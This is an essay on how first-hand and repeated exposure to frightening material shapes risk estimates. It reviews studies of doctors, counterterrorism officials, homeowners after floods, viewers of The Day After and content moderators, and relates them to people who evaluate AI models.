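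"20%" and "20 out of 100" mean the same thing, so no evidence could justify the difference between the two groups' judgments. But we can't tell from the experiment which group was wrong. The clinicians who read "20%" may have been too relaxed about a patient with a one in five chance of hurting somebody. Slovic and colleagues think frequencies evoke more frightening images, presumably because "20 out of 100" makes a reader picture 20 violent people. That suggests the difference comes more from fear than from recall, although a clinician might also be picturing patients from memory.

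In *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, forensic clinicians gave quite different probabilities depending on the response scale printed on the form, so they may not have had a definite number in mind beforehand. If AI evaluators are similar, two of them could disagree about a risk partly because their forms used different scales.

AI test results often come as frequencies, like AISI's 3 successes in 10 attempts. Converting them to percentages might make them less frightening but would hide the number of attempts.

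### Doctors after something goes wrong

Doctors prescribe warfarin, a blood thinner, to people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can cause strokes, but the drug can also cause serious bleeding. Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues (2006) used medical records from Ontario to compare how the same doctors treated other patients with atrial fibrillation before and after one of their patients bled while taking warfarin. The odds that a patient received warfarin were 21% lower after the bleed. For a doctor who had been prescribing it to half of such patients, that would mean a fall to about 44%. The true effect could plausibly have been anything from a 38% reduction in the odds to no reduction.

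Choudhry and colleagues found no significant change in doctors' warfarin prescribing after a patient who wasn't taking the drug had a stroke, although such a stroke should make a doctor more willing to prescribe it. They also found no change in the same doctors' prescribing of ACE inhibitors, a type of blood pressure drug, so having a patient bleed on warfarin doesn't seem to have made doctors wary of drugs in general.

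Could the reduction have been reasonable? Suppose that trials of 5,000 patients had found 100 serious bleeds, a rate of 2%. One more patient and one more bleed would raise the rate to 101 in 5,001, or 2.02%, which is no reason to change anyone's treatment. A doctor might still learn something local from a bleed, for instance that the clinic checks patients' blood too rarely. But a stroke can also reveal a local problem, namely that the doctor is leaving too many patients untreated. A doctor who learns from bleeds and not from strokes will end up prescribing too little, even if each reaction to a bleed seems sensible. (The study could have missed a small response to strokes, so the asymmetry is likely but not certain.)

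Guilt or fear of blame may explain this better than recall does. A patient's stroke is presumably as memorable as a bleed, but the doctor had prescribed the drug that caused the bleed, while the stroke came from the disease. The reduction was also larger when more time had passed since the bleed, whereas the effect of a passing fright would have faded. The records don't show what the doctors felt, so this explanation remains a guess.

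Obstetricians also seem to avoid a delivery method just after a complication with it. In The Conversation's *People use mental shortcuts to make difficult decisions*, the health economist Manasvini Singh describes a study of 231 doctors and more than 86,000 deliveries over 21 years at two academic hospitals. Doctors were more likely to deliver the next patient by caesarean after a complication in a vaginal delivery, and 3.4% more likely to switch to a vaginal delivery after a complication in a caesarean. Singh told Quartz that a complication in a vaginal delivery may slightly lower a doctor's personal threshold for performing a caesarean, though the study didn't focus on the mechanism.

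The obstetricians reacted to both kinds of complication, unlike the doctors who prescribed warfarin. Both findings would make sense if doctors mainly avoid repeating an action that hurt someone. An obstetrician has to choose one delivery method or the other, so every complication follows from something the doctor did. But when an untreated patient has a stroke, the doctor has no action to avoid repeating.

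Doctors who switched delivery methods after a complication were probably making a mistake. One complication is weak evidence about which method is safer in general, and even weaker evidence about which is safer for the next patient, whose own condition should decide the choice. According to UMass Amherst, where Singh worked, doctors switched whether or not the next patient's condition called for it. *The heuristics of childbirth* reports that patients often did worse as a result, and that the habit was common among more experienced doctors too. In an article that Medical Xpress (2021) also published, Singh suggests that the doctors were following a rule called win-stay/lose-shift, which means repeating what worked last time and changing what didn't. Researchers have seen rats, bees and children follow it. Following the rule requires neither fear nor any opinion about probabilities, so an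 expert who acts differently after a bad case may not have changed their risk estimate.

### Doctors after a diagnosis

The most detailed of these studies, *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021), examined 416,720 visits by patients with shortness of breath to 7,370 emergency doctors at 104 American hospitals for military veterans. Shortness of breath can be a sign of a pulmonary embolism, a dangerous blood clot in the lungs, and the doctors tested for one in 9.0% of visits. In the ten days after a doctor diagnosed an embolism, that doctor's testing rate was 1.4 percentage points higher than in the ten days before, an increase of about 15%, even though nothing had necessarily gone wrong in the diagnosed case. Ly allowed for risk factors such as a fast pulse, cancer and recent surgery.

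Embolisms aren't contagious, so one patient's clot is almost no evidence that the next patient has one. Ly also found no sign that the later patients were at higher risk. It therefore seems unlikely that the doctors were testing the right number of patients both before and after the diagnosis. But Ly couldn't tell whether they tested too many afterwards or had been testing too few until the diagnosis reminded them of the risk.

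If the diagnosis had taught doctors something true, the increase in testing should have lasted, whereas a brief increase would look more like a reminder wearing off. Ly found no statistically significant increase over the 50 days after the first ten, but points out that these data are also compatible with an increase as large as the first one. Testing averaged 0.87 points higher in the 60 days after a diagnosis than in the 60 days before. An increase confined to the first ten days would have raised that average by only about 0.23 points. The two comparisons use different baselines, but some of the increase probably lasted longer than ten days.

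Recall explains Ly's result better than fear does. Doctors did not test more for embolism after diagnosing a collapsed lung, and they ordered no more thyroid tests or hand X-rays than usual after diagnosing an embolism. The newspaper readers in Johnson and Tversky's study, by contrast, raised their estimates for all kinds of deaths. Patients also can't sue these doctors personally for malpractice, so fear of a lawsuit is a less likely explanation than it would be elsewhere. But Ly did not measure memory or emotion, and says only that the results are consistent with the availability heuristic.

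In a later study, researchers could identify a mistake by doctors only because they knew what happened to the patients. RT Magazine's *Bias May Affect Testing for Pulmonary Embolism* describes research on patients with heart failure who came to emergency departments short of breath. Doctors were a third less likely to test for an embolism when the recorded reason for the visit mentioned the heart failure. Yet over the next 30 days, these patients turned out to have embolisms just as often as the others, so the doctors were wrong to feel reassured and test them less.

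Doctors get far more feedback than most people who estimate risks, but much of it is one-sided. A doctor who prescribes warfarin finds out which patients bleed, but can't tell which ones would have had a stroke without it. An emergency doctor gets a scan result within hours, but may never hear about an embolism in a patient sent home without a scan. Feedback corrects people's judgement only if they hear about both kinds of error. If they hear mostly about one kind, more experience could make their estimates worse.

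### The officials who read the threat matrix

After the September 11 attacks, the president of the United States and senior advisers began the day with what they called the threat matrix. In *Bill Moyers talks with Jack Goldsmith* (Bill Moyers Journal, 2007), Goldsmith describes it as a chart of every threat against the country or its allies from the previous 24 hours, with notes on sources and credibility. He worked on counterterrorism law as head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel from October 2003 to June 2004. The matrix's readers resemble AI evaluators more closely than doctors do, because they read frightening material as part of their job, few outsiders could see it, and other people relied on their view of the danger.

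Goldsmith's memoir, *The Terror Presidency* (2007), describes a powerful effect on these readers' judgement. George Tenet, the director of the CIA, had written that nobody could read what crossed his desk every day without being scared to death. Goldsmith thought the same of everyone he knew who read the matrix regularly. The reports were frightening partly because they seldom indicated who would attack, where or when. The Cato Institute, a think tank, quotes the memoir's conclusion that this "produced an aggressive, panicked attitude that assumed the worst about threats". In his Senate testimony that October, *Preserving the Rule of Law in the Fight Against Terrorism* (2007), Goldsmith made the same point without the word "panicked" and defended the attitude.

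Much of the material that frightened the readers was worthless. In *Chasing Ghosts*, a critical history of American counterterrorism, Mueller and Stewart (2016) quote one regular reader, the intelligence analyst Philip Mudd, who called much of the matrix "trash". One entry recorded a blackmail threat from the Philippines, based on an email that demanded a sum dozens of digits long and ended with a cartoon villain's laugh. Mueller and Stewart estimate that, even on generous assumptions, only one in 10,000 of the government's terrorism leads pointed to anything real.

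Many of the forecasts from this period were badly wrong. According to Goldsmith, the officials who set limits on interrogation in the summer of 2002 were sure there would be bodies in the streets by the first anniversary of the September 11 attacks. He joined the government only that September, so he must have heard this from others. Intelligence sources told reporters in 2002 that between 2,000 and 5,000 trained al-Qaeda operatives were in the United States. By early 2005, the FBI had still not found a single true al-Qaeda sleeper cell in the country.

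People who didn't read the matrix were wrong too, so this doesn't show that the matrix caused the errors. In a 2006 poll cited by Mueller and Stewart, 79% of more than 100 foreign-policy experts thought an attack on the scale of September 11 was likely or certain by the end of 2011. Most of these experts had worked in government, but presumably not all of them were getting the daily briefing. The surveys by Fischhoff and colleagues showed that the public also overestimated the danger. Measuring the matrix's own effect would have required estimates from similar officials who didn't read it, and nobody seems to have collected them.

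The readers also had reasonable grounds for alarm. In late 2001 the September 11 attacks had just happened, and Michael Morell, who briefed the president for the CIA, recalls thousands of reports that strongly indicated another attack. Outsiders didn't have those reports. Mueller and Stewart accept that the fear was a sensible extrapolation at the time, but they object that officials were certain when the same facts were also consistent with September 11 being an exception.

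A sound warning can also seem mistaken afterward if people act on it and prevent the harm. Morell suggests this happened after a 2007 intelligence report warned that al-Qaeda was planning major attacks on the United States, because the government responded with more aggressive operations. Mueller and Stewart reply that Morell's only example is a failed plot to bomb the New York subway two years later. If prevention were the main reason major attacks didn't happen, we would expect investigators to have uncovered many serious plots. Mueller and Stewart count 62 cases of Islamist terrorism aimed at the United States after September 11, involving about 100 people, and judge most of the plotters incompetent. Operations abroad may have stopped other plots before they left any trace, so prevention could explain part of the lack of major attacks, but probably not most of it.

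Goldsmith's own defence is more about how destructive an attack could be than how likely it was. He told the Senate that the threats were possible and could be enormously destructive, so any responsible leader would often have to assume the worst. That can be a good reason to act, but it doesn't make an attack any more likely. Officials may give the same orders whether they are planning for the worst or expecting it, but only expecting it is a forecasting error.

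The officials' estimates look worst in how they changed over time. Tenet wrote in 2007 that nothing he learned in the three years after September 11 led him to doubt that al-Qaeda had cells in the country. Suppose an official was initially 90% confident that such cells existed and thought that, if they did, they had an 80% chance of attacking in any given year. Under Bayes' rule, that confidence would fall to about 7% after three years without an attack. If the official thought the cells were patient and had only a 30% chance of attacking each year, it would still fall to about 76%. Goldsmith, by contrast, predicted that the next Democratic president would be even more anxious, especially if there was no attack in the meantime.

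Part of the reason may be that readers rarely learned how a threat turned out. An entry appeared on the list when a lead came in and reappeared only if new information arrived. On his last morning as head of the Transportation Security Administration in January 2009, Kip Hawley read that four young men had died at a remote camp in Algeria, possibly in a biochemical accident. He wondered whether they had been practising for an attack in Washington. Mueller and Stewart note that Hawley never explains in his memoir what the report led to. The thousands of leads that came to nothing should have been reassuring, but a threat that dropped off the list would not have reassured anyone in Hawley's position.

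Fear of blame is another explanation. An official worried about a congressional inquiry has reason to report a high risk whatever he or she believes, so the official's private estimate need not be wrong. Goldsmith told Government Executive (*Principle and Peril*, 2007) that if his legal advice had let an attack through, people would have judged him a fool. Mueller and Stewart describe the same incentive among those who compiled the matrix, none of whom wanted to shorten the list in case they removed the threat that turned out to be real.

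Fear did not determine every judgement. In an interview on Fresh Air's *From HBO, Three to Watch This Weekend* (2007), Goldsmith said that the threat reports "scared the wits out of" officials in the White House. He and James Comey, the acting attorney general, read the same reports, but in 2004 they still refused to approve part of a counterterrorism programme that the White House thought necessary. However, they were answering a legal question, so they could reason from the law and not only from the reports. Someone estimating how likely an attack is has less to rely on besides the reports.

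### How far AI evaluators are in the same position

Like the people who compiled the matrix, red-teamers have the job of finding bad news. The Cato Institute quotes a Pentagon official as saying, "Scanning for threats is what we get paid to do." Just Security's *Hyping the Terrorist Threat* adds that intelligence analysts tend to know one threat too narrowly to compare it with others, and that offices assigned to a particular terrorist group have an incentive to overstate what it can do. An evaluator who works only on cyberattacks could have the same difficulty comparing threats, and a team whose budget depends on the danger has the same incentive to overstate it. Unlike the counterterrorism offices, AI companies may also have an incentive to find that a model is safe enough to sell.

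Evaluators find out within hours whether a model completed a task, so they can become good at predicting test results. But they seldom find out whether a dangerous capability led to harm, and if no harm follows, they can't easily tell whether the danger was small or the safeguards worked. When they estimate harm, the feedback they get is much more like Hawley's than like that of an emergency doctor waiting for a scan.

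The warfarin study suggests that responsibility matters too. An evaluator who approves a model that later injures people is in a similar position to the doctor whose patient bled. One who blocks a useful model may never meet anyone it would have helped. If evaluators react as those doctors did, they will become more cautious after a bad approval but no less cautious after a needless delay. This effect should be weaker for most evaluators, because they only report results and don't make the final decision.

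Evaluators have a large advantage over the matrix's readers because they can usually repeat the test. Hawley couldn't rerun the events in Algeria to see how often four dead men at a camp meant a planned attack, but an evaluator who sees a model break into a practice network can run the exercise another 50 times and count how often the model breaks in.

One alarming case can also be much better evidence for an evaluator than for a doctor. Doctors already have trials involving thousands of patients, and one patient's embolism has no bearing on whether an unrelated patient has one. A new AI model has no such record, and its successes all come from the same system, so the first time it completes a dangerous task may reveal a lot about what it will do next. The medical studies therefore don't show that evaluators should barely react to a single result. A 15% increase was hard to justify for the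 emergency doctors, but it could be far too small for an evaluator who has just seen a model do something no earlier model could.

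## Can seeing a danger at first hand make an estimate more accurate?

Seeing a danger at first hand can make an estimate more accurate, especially for someone who had acted as if it would never happen. People tend to discount rare events they haven't experienced, and one encounter can correct this, though it can also overcorrect. The evidence comes from gambling experiments, flood insurance sales and surveys about a film. It is stronger for the benefit of the information people get from an encounter than for the benefit of the fright.

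### Reading about a rare event and meeting one

Parents who look up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough can read that up to one child in 1,000 develops a high fever afterwards, and that about one in 14,000 has a seizure. Their doctor knows the same figures but has also vaccinated many children and seen nearly all of them go home well. There is a 93% chance that a doctor who has vaccinated 1,000 children has never seen a seizure. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) suggest in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* that this difference in experience is one reason doctors and parents disagree about vaccination.

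In a study of 100 students in Israel, half read a description of each gamble, with its outcomes and probabilities. The others saw two buttons on a screen and could press each as often as they liked to see what it paid, before choosing one to play for real money. One problem offered a choice between losing 3 points for certain and taking a 10% chance of losing 32. Of the students who read the probabilities, 36% took the gamble, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. Across six problems, the two groups' choices differed by an average of 36 percentage points. All the differences were consistent with people giving rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn from experience.

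Luck explains much of this. The typical student pressed the buttons only about 15 times per problem, and 78% saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the problem with the 32-point loss, all 12 students who saw the loss less often than expected took the gamble, compared with 6 of the other 13.

We can work out how badly a small sample misleads people. Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening on each try, and a large number of people watch 20 tries each. The chance of never seeing the event is 0.98²⁰, or 67%. If these people base their estimates only on what they saw, the results look like this:

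| Times the event happened in 20 tries | Share of people | Their estimate | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0% | 0.0200 |
| 1 | 27% | 5% | 0.0205 |
| 2 | 5% | 10% | 0.0260 |

Someone who knew the true figure would have an average Brier score of 0.0196. Two-thirds of the people underestimate the risk, and the rest overestimate it by a factor of at least two and a half. By this score, people who have seen the event once do slightly worse than people who have never seen it. But an estimate of 0% adds only a small error to the Brier score here, while someone who thinks the chance is zero may take no precautions. Their estimates would be much more accurate if they combined their records. Fifty people would have 1,000 tries and about 20 events between them, and their joint estimate would usually fall between 1% and 3%.

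Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that this kind of sampling error accounts for the difference between description and experience. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) argues that people underweight rare events more than sampling error can explain. One possible reason is that people give more weight to recent experience. Hertwig and colleagues could predict 75% of the students' choices from the second half of the students' button presses, but only 59% from the first half. A rare event probably hasn't happened lately, so people who rely on recent experience will tend to neglect it even if they have seen it before.

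Weber (2006), in *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk*, concludes that people worry too little about rare events most of the time and too much just after one has happened. Weber was writing about climate change, which scientists working in the Arctic can see for themselves but most other people can't. Weber suggests giving the public an experience closer to the scientists', perhaps by simulating the future of places that people care about.

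A demonstration of a dangerous AI model could also improve the risk estimate of an official who has used a chatbot every day for two years without any harm. Those hundreds of uneventful uses may have left the official feeling that the risk is zero, even after reading briefing papers about it. Watching a model break into a network would give the official the experience of danger that those uses did not. The official would not learn how often this happens, though, since whoever arranged the demonstration chose a successful run to show.

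There is some evidence that first-hand experience improves people's use of probabilities. Hertwig and colleagues cite research in which doctors reasoned properly with base rates they had learned from their own patients, but not with base rates they had read as numbers. However, those doctors had learned from many patients, most of them presumably unremarkable. An evaluator would get the equivalent experience by reading all 50 transcripts from a test, including the 49 failures.

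### Homeowners after a flood

Home insurance in the United States doesn't cover floods, so homeowners decide each year whether to buy a separate policy through a federal programme. In *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, Gallagher (2013) tracked these policies in communities nationwide from 1990 to 2007. In communities hit by a large flood, policies per person rose by 8% in the year of the flood and were 9% above the pre-flood level a year later. They then declined steadily, and after nine years Gallagher could no longer distinguish them from that level. *What Drives Households to Buy Flood Insurance?* (2014) describes a similar pattern in Georgia, where recent floods raised purchases but the effect soon faded.

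Price doesn't explain the rise, because the government charges nearly the same rates before and after a flood. Homeowners also learned very little from the flood that they couldn't have known already, since they have access to detailed flood maps and most communities have decades of records. Suppose a town has had five floods in 50 years. Another flood the next year would raise the average only from 10% a year to just under 12%. But a resident who thinks only about the last five years might raise their estimate from zero to 20%, then drop it back to zero five years later.

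Gallagher found that homeowners behaved more like this resident. Their pattern of purchases fit a model in which people had forgotten older floods or never knew about them, but not one in which people applied Bayes' rule to the full 50-year record. Newcomers may be part of the reason, since coverage fell quickly in communities with growing populations and stayed fairly level in shrinking ones, though Gallagher's other evidence on migration was mixed.

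People who had only seen a flood on the news also reacted. Communities that escaped a flood but shared a television market with the flooded area increased their insurance coverage by about a third as much as flooded communities did. They reacted just as strongly when the flooded community's history was quite unlike their own, so they don't seem to have considered how much they could learn from its flood about their own risk. An evaluator could make the same mistake by becoming more worried about one model after an alarming result from a very different one.

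Homeowners were probably better calibrated just after a flood than nine years later. Gallagher assumes that each community's chance of flooding stayed constant throughout, so homeowners' beliefs about that chance should hardly have changed. Insurance purchases aren't stated probabilities, so we can't calculate a Brier score from them. But most researchers think too few homeowners buy flood insurance, and people who forget past floods will tend to underestimate their risk.

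There are two reasons to doubt that homeowners' estimates of flood risk became more accurate. Flood insurance costs most homeowners 30 to 40% more than the government's estimate of their expected damage, so someone who turns down a policy may have judged the risk correctly. The reaction to televised floods also suggests that some people bought insurance without any new reason to. If homeowners' estimates did become more accurate, it was partly because they had started too low, so almost anything that raised them would have helped.

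People can sometimes adjust their beliefs by about the right amount after alarming events. Davis (2004) found that changes in people's beliefs about a cluster of cancer cases were consistent with Bayes' rule. Gallagher (2014) points out that those cases all occurred within three years, while the floods in a community's history are spread over decades. Nearly all the evidence about advanced AI models is also recent, so evaluators have less old evidence to forget than homeowners judging flood risk do.

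### The Day After

In November 1983, more than 80 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the Midwest. It showed what a nuclear war would be like, but offered little evidence about how likely one was. A viewer who reasoned well might therefore have concluded that a war would be worse than they had thought, but not much more likely.

*Before and After "The Day After"* (Adams, 1984) describes a national telephone survey on the evening the television film *The Day After* was broadcast, with 510 interviews before the film and 418 after it. The survey found no sign of a change in how likely people thought nuclear war was, or in how severe they thought it would be. The published version, *Before and after the day after* (Crossen, Smith and colleagues, 1986), also concludes that the film did not transform people's views of nuclear war.

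Other researchers found that the film changed how people felt and what they expected a war to be like. Nelson and Slem (1984), in *Attitudes about Arms Control and Effects of "The Day After"*, gave 370 students the same questionnaire eight days before the film and ten days after it. Only the students who watched it became significantly more anxious about nuclear war and more convinced of its harmful effects. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed other studies from the same period and found that people thought about nuclear war more often for a few weeks after watching. They also expected less food, worse medical care and fewer survivors, and some worried more. But the film had essentially no effect on how likely they thought a war was.

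One careful survey, Schofield and Pavelchak's *Fallout From The Day After* (1989), had a different result. They interviewed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards, and found changes in people's estimates of the probability of nuclear war, their feelings and their expectations of survival. Many of these changes also appeared in people who hadn't watched, which Schofield and Pavelchak attribute partly to the publicity surrounding the film. Other news may also have contributed, as the astronomer Carl Sagan and his team were campaigning at the time to warn the public that a nuclear war could make crops freeze and fail (Powell, master's thesis).

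Both surveys could be right. Adams's team interviewed people before and after the film on a single evening, which largely excluded the influence of other news, but they would have missed any effect of the publicity in earlier weeks or any change of mind that took a few days. Schofield and Pavelchak could detect both, but couldn't easily separate them from the effects of everything else that happened that month.

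Comparing viewers with non-viewers also has a problem, because people chose whether to watch the film. The thesis *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* found that seeing it had no effect, but also that people who felt they had more control over political events were more likely to watch it.

None of these surveys can show whether the film made anyone's estimate more accurate. Fiske cites a survey in Pittsburgh where people put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one-third on average, and one in Chicago where they put it at one-half. No such war has happened since, but we can't tell from that whether the right figure was 5% or 40%.

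The surveys do show how far people's worry about a war can differ from how likely they think it is. Fiske also describes survivalists, who built shelters and stored food. They rated nuclear war as relatively likely but did not report worrying about it, apparently because they expected to survive. Many viewers of the film, by contrast, became more worried without thinking a war more likely.

A short newspaper story about one death had raised Johnson and Tversky's participants' estimates for all kinds of deaths, so it is a little surprising that the film didn't raise estimates more consistently. Perhaps people already had settled views about nuclear war after decades of hearing about it, but had never thought about how many Americans die in floods each year. If so, a frightening demonstration should most influence people who haven't yet formed an estimate of the risk from AI.

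### Demonstrations of AI

Nobody appears to have published an experiment comparing the risk estimates of people who watched an AI model do something dangerous with those of people who only read the results. *The Day After* is an imperfect substitute because an AI demonstration provides evidence about likelihood as well as severity. A legislator who thought no model could break into a company network should raise their risk estimate after watching one break into a realistic copy.

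A useful experiment would give all participants the same written results, including the number of attempts, and randomly choose half of them to watch a recording as well. Participants would then give separate estimates of the model's capability, the risk of harm in the next year and the risk of eventual catastrophe. They would also be asked about dangers unrelated to AI, because Weber warns that raising people's concern about one risk can lower their concern about others.

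If the people who watched the recording gave higher estimates, those estimates might be more accurate. A recording can contain details that a summary leaves out, such as how the model recovered after its first approach failed, and a person who notices them may forecast better. To find out, the researchers would need to ask some questions that resolve within a few months, such as whether the next version of the model will succeed more often, and check which group's answers were more accurate.

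### What fear might be good for

If seeing a danger improves an estimate, the improvement could come from the facts learned rather than from the fear. Philosophers, psychologists and lawyers have long disagreed about whether emotion belongs in judgements of risk. Much of their disagreement is about how much weight to give a harm, and a good reason to give a harm more weight is not necessarily a reason to think it more likely.

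In a 2004 article, *Risk as Analysis and Risk as Feelings*, Paul Slovic and colleagues argued that people can't use analysis well unless feeling guides it. Weber agrees, citing the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with damage to part of the frontal lobes. These patients could still reason about the consequences of a choice, but they had lost their normal emotional reactions to them and often made terrible decisions. In a card game that Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues described in 1997, some of these patients kept choosing from losing decks even after they had worked out which decks were bad, because they lacked the emotional reaction that makes people avoid a loss.

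The healthy players in the same experiment began to sweat before reaching for a bad deck, and to avoid it, before they could explain what was wrong with it. This suggests that a feeling can reflect the odds before a person can put them into words. But in 2004, Tiago Maia and James McClelland found that players of this game knew more about the decks than the original interviews showed, so the feeling may not have come first. The players had also drawn many cards and seen the result each time. An evaluator who has seen years of test results might have a similarly useful feeling, at least about whether a model will pass a test, but nobody has had comparable practice with AI catastrophes.

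The philosopher Sabine Roeser argues that emotions can reveal morally important features of a risk that a calculation leaves out. Indignation, for instance, may alert us that the people exposed to a danger never agreed to it, or that others will benefit. That is a good reason not to dismiss an evaluator who is appalled by a test result. But Roeser's argument concerns whether a risk is acceptable, not how likely the harm is. If a company imposes a 0.3% risk on people without their consent, the evaluator's indignation may be justified even if 0.3% is the correct estimate.

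Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, is much more suspicious of fear. He argues that strong emotion makes people focus on the worst outcome and neglect its probability, as in the electric-shock experiments. He concludes that governments shouldn't simply give frightened citizens the protection they demand. This is an objection to weighting a harm by how much people fear it, but it doesn't show that frightened people state the wrong probability.

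Dan Kahan, another legal scholar, objects that the fear Sunstein treats as a mistake often expresses people's values. He argues that people fear activities that conflict with their idea of a good society, which is why attitudes to guns or nuclear power tend to follow cultural divisions. Someone who distrusts large companies may find an AI company's test results more frightening than someone who admires inventors, even though both have read the same results. Kahan may be right that officials should take such values seriously. But his work also suggests that people adjust their beliefs about the facts to fit their values, and if so, fear is a reason to check a stated probability more closely.

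Fear could still make an estimate more accurate indirectly, by leading people to look for more evidence. Fiske reports that after *The Day After*, viewers rang a toll-free number and contacted antinuclear groups, mainly to ask for information. The effect on their estimates would depend on the information they received, and antinuclear groups were unlikely to give a balanced account of the chance of war. Similarly, an evaluator who responds to fear by running the test another 50 times is more likely to reach an accurate estimate than one who responds by reading about other break-ins.

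## Does repeated exposure increase alarm or dull it?

Repeated exposure can increase alarm or dull it, and it may do both to the same person. Most of the people described so far had a single fright, such as a newspaper story, a film or a patient who bled, whereas evaluators may read alarming results every week. Content moderators, who review violent and abusive posts for social media companies, often come to think worse of people in general while reacting less to each new post. Engineers and managers who work with a hazard that hasn't yet hurt anyone tend to get used to it. Researchers seldom asked any of these people for probabilities, so the studies are better evidence of the direction of the effect than of its size.

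### Vicarious trauma and related conditions

In 1990 the psychologists Lisa McCann and Laurie Anne Pearlman described how hearing about one client's trauma after another can affect therapists. They called this effect vicarious trauma. According to *Qualitative Evaluation of a Vicarious Trauma e-learning Initiative*, a study of cancer helpline workers, it builds up over time and can change how a worker sees the world, how safe they feel and how far they trust others. The theory is that people interpret events through general beliefs built from experience, and that clients' stories become part of a therapist's experience.

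People often confuse it with three other conditions. Secondary traumatic stress resembles post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), with symptoms such as intrusive images and constant alertness. *Personal trauma history and secondary traumatic stress in mental health professionals* notes that it can follow a single exposure. Spence and Bifulco (2023), in *The psychological impacts of content moderation on content moderators*, describe burnout as emotional exhaustion, cynicism and a reduced sense of accomplishment. Moral injury can occur when people do, fail to prevent or witness something that violates their moral beliefs.

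A person could have any of these three conditions and still judge risks as before. A moderator who has nightmares about a murder video may still know how rare murder is. Only vicarious trauma is defined as a change in beliefs about how dangerous the world is, so it bears most directly on risk estimates. However, *Vicarious Post-traumatic Growth in Professionals Exposed to Traumatogenic Material* points out that many researchers use the terms interchangeably. Critics also say that the concept of vicarious trauma doesn't explain why the same experience changes some people and not others.

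*The Ugliness of It Seeps into Me* describes such a change in female psychologists who mainly treated survivors of sexual assault. They had become much more aware of how vulnerable women are to sexual violence, but also more cynical, and they felt less safe themselves. Some of this may have been accurate learning, since people who rarely hear about sexual violence can easily underestimate it. But these clients came to the psychologists because they had been assaulted, so the number of survivors a psychologist treats is poor evidence of how common assault is among everyone else.

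### How distressed moderators are

Content moderators see far more material than therapists do. They often have 10 to 30 seconds to decide whether a post breaks the rules, and some make thousands of these decisions in a shift. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one international company. They measured psychological distress over the previous week on a scale from 0 to 40, and secondary and vicarious trauma on a 17-item scale with statements such as "most people are not trustworthy" and "I often feel sad".

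About 24% of the moderators had moderate to severe distress. An earlier survey by the same research group found 35%, but anyone online who said they were a moderator could take it, and people harmed by the job may have been more likely to respond.

Moderators who saw distressing content every day scored about 4.5 points higher for distress than those who saw it weekly or monthly. They also scored almost 9 points higher on the trauma scale, which runs from 17 to 85. Spence and DeMarco call this a dose–response effect, but the frequency of exposure seems to have mattered only when it was daily. Moderators with weekly or monthly exposure scored just 0.2 points higher for distress than those who saw such content less often.

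The measure of exposure is also questionable, because moderators reported how often they saw content that they found distressing. Someone who is easily upset would report more of it than a colleague with an identical queue, and someone who no longer reacts would report almost none. Part of the link between exposure and distress may therefore reflect how people react to the material rather than how much of it they see.

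The survey had no comparison group. Spence and DeMarco cite a study in which 17% of students had moderate to severe distress, and another in which adults in the general population scored an average of 4.7, compared with 10.7 for the moderators. Both groups differed from the moderators in much more than their jobs. Customer support staff at the same company would have made a better comparison. We know little about them, but half of the 89 moderators who had moved over from customer support said the move had improved their wellbeing. Spence and DeMarco suggest that the company's tailored support for moderators may be the reason.

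Other research leaves much the same gaps. The Psychologist's *Invisible workers, hidden dangers* noted that nobody had baseline rates of these conditions for moderators, and that academic research was scarce apart from a review by Steiger, Bharucha and colleagues (2021), *The Psychological Well-Being of Content Moderators*. Gonzalez and Matias (2025), in *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review*, found little agreement even on what such studies should measure. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *I've Seen Enough*, surveyed 166 moderators internationally, but only once, so they couldn't observe change over time. *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators* followed moderators in a psychological support programme for 18 months, so it is hard to tell how the work alone would have affected them.

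None of these measures is a risk estimate. The trauma scale comes closest because it includes questions about trust, but its score combines them with questions about sadness and separating work from personal life. Spence and DeMarco report only the total scores, so we can't tell whether the moderators with daily exposure were more distrustful or just sadder.

### What moderators come to believe

Most of the evidence on beliefs comes from interviews with content moderators. Spence and Bifulco's team interviewed 11 moderators, across eight countries, whose work included images of child sexual abuse. The moderators described a darker view of the world and more cynicism about people, and a couple of the women had become suspicious of men in general. One moderator had warned an aunt to watch her child more closely, even during a simple game.

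Some of these moderators said they had lived in a bubble before taking the job, and a person who thinks child abuse hardly ever happens ought to change their mind after seeing evidence of it every day. The moderators could still have come to overestimate how many men are abusers. Nobody interviewed them before they started work or asked them to estimate the figure, so we have only their own account of how they changed.

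Police officers who investigate online child abuse do similar work. Spence and Bifulco cite studies that found high rates of secondary traumatic stress and absence among these officers, but also a survey in which officers reported higher wellbeing than adults in general. Those findings concern officers' feelings, while Gonzalez and Matias describe changes in beliefs. Drawing on research about police, including child-exploitation investigators, they write that vicarious trauma makes people less trustful, more fearful and more cynical, and that these views can persist after a person leaves the job. Suspecting abuse everywhere may make an investigator better at protecting children than suspecting it nowhere, but it would make their estimate of how common abusers are unreliable.

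Moderators can also pick up false beliefs from the posts they review. For *The Trauma Floor*, Newton (2019) interviewed a dozen current and former employees of a company that moderated Facebook posts in Phoenix, Arizona. Six moderators said that conspiracy theories were often well received at work, and one employee was trying to convince colleagues that the Earth is flat. After the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, moderators were horrified at first, but some began to doubt the official account as more conspiracy posts arrived. One man, whom Newton calls Randy, watched so many videos denying that September 11 was a terrorist attack that he came to believe them.

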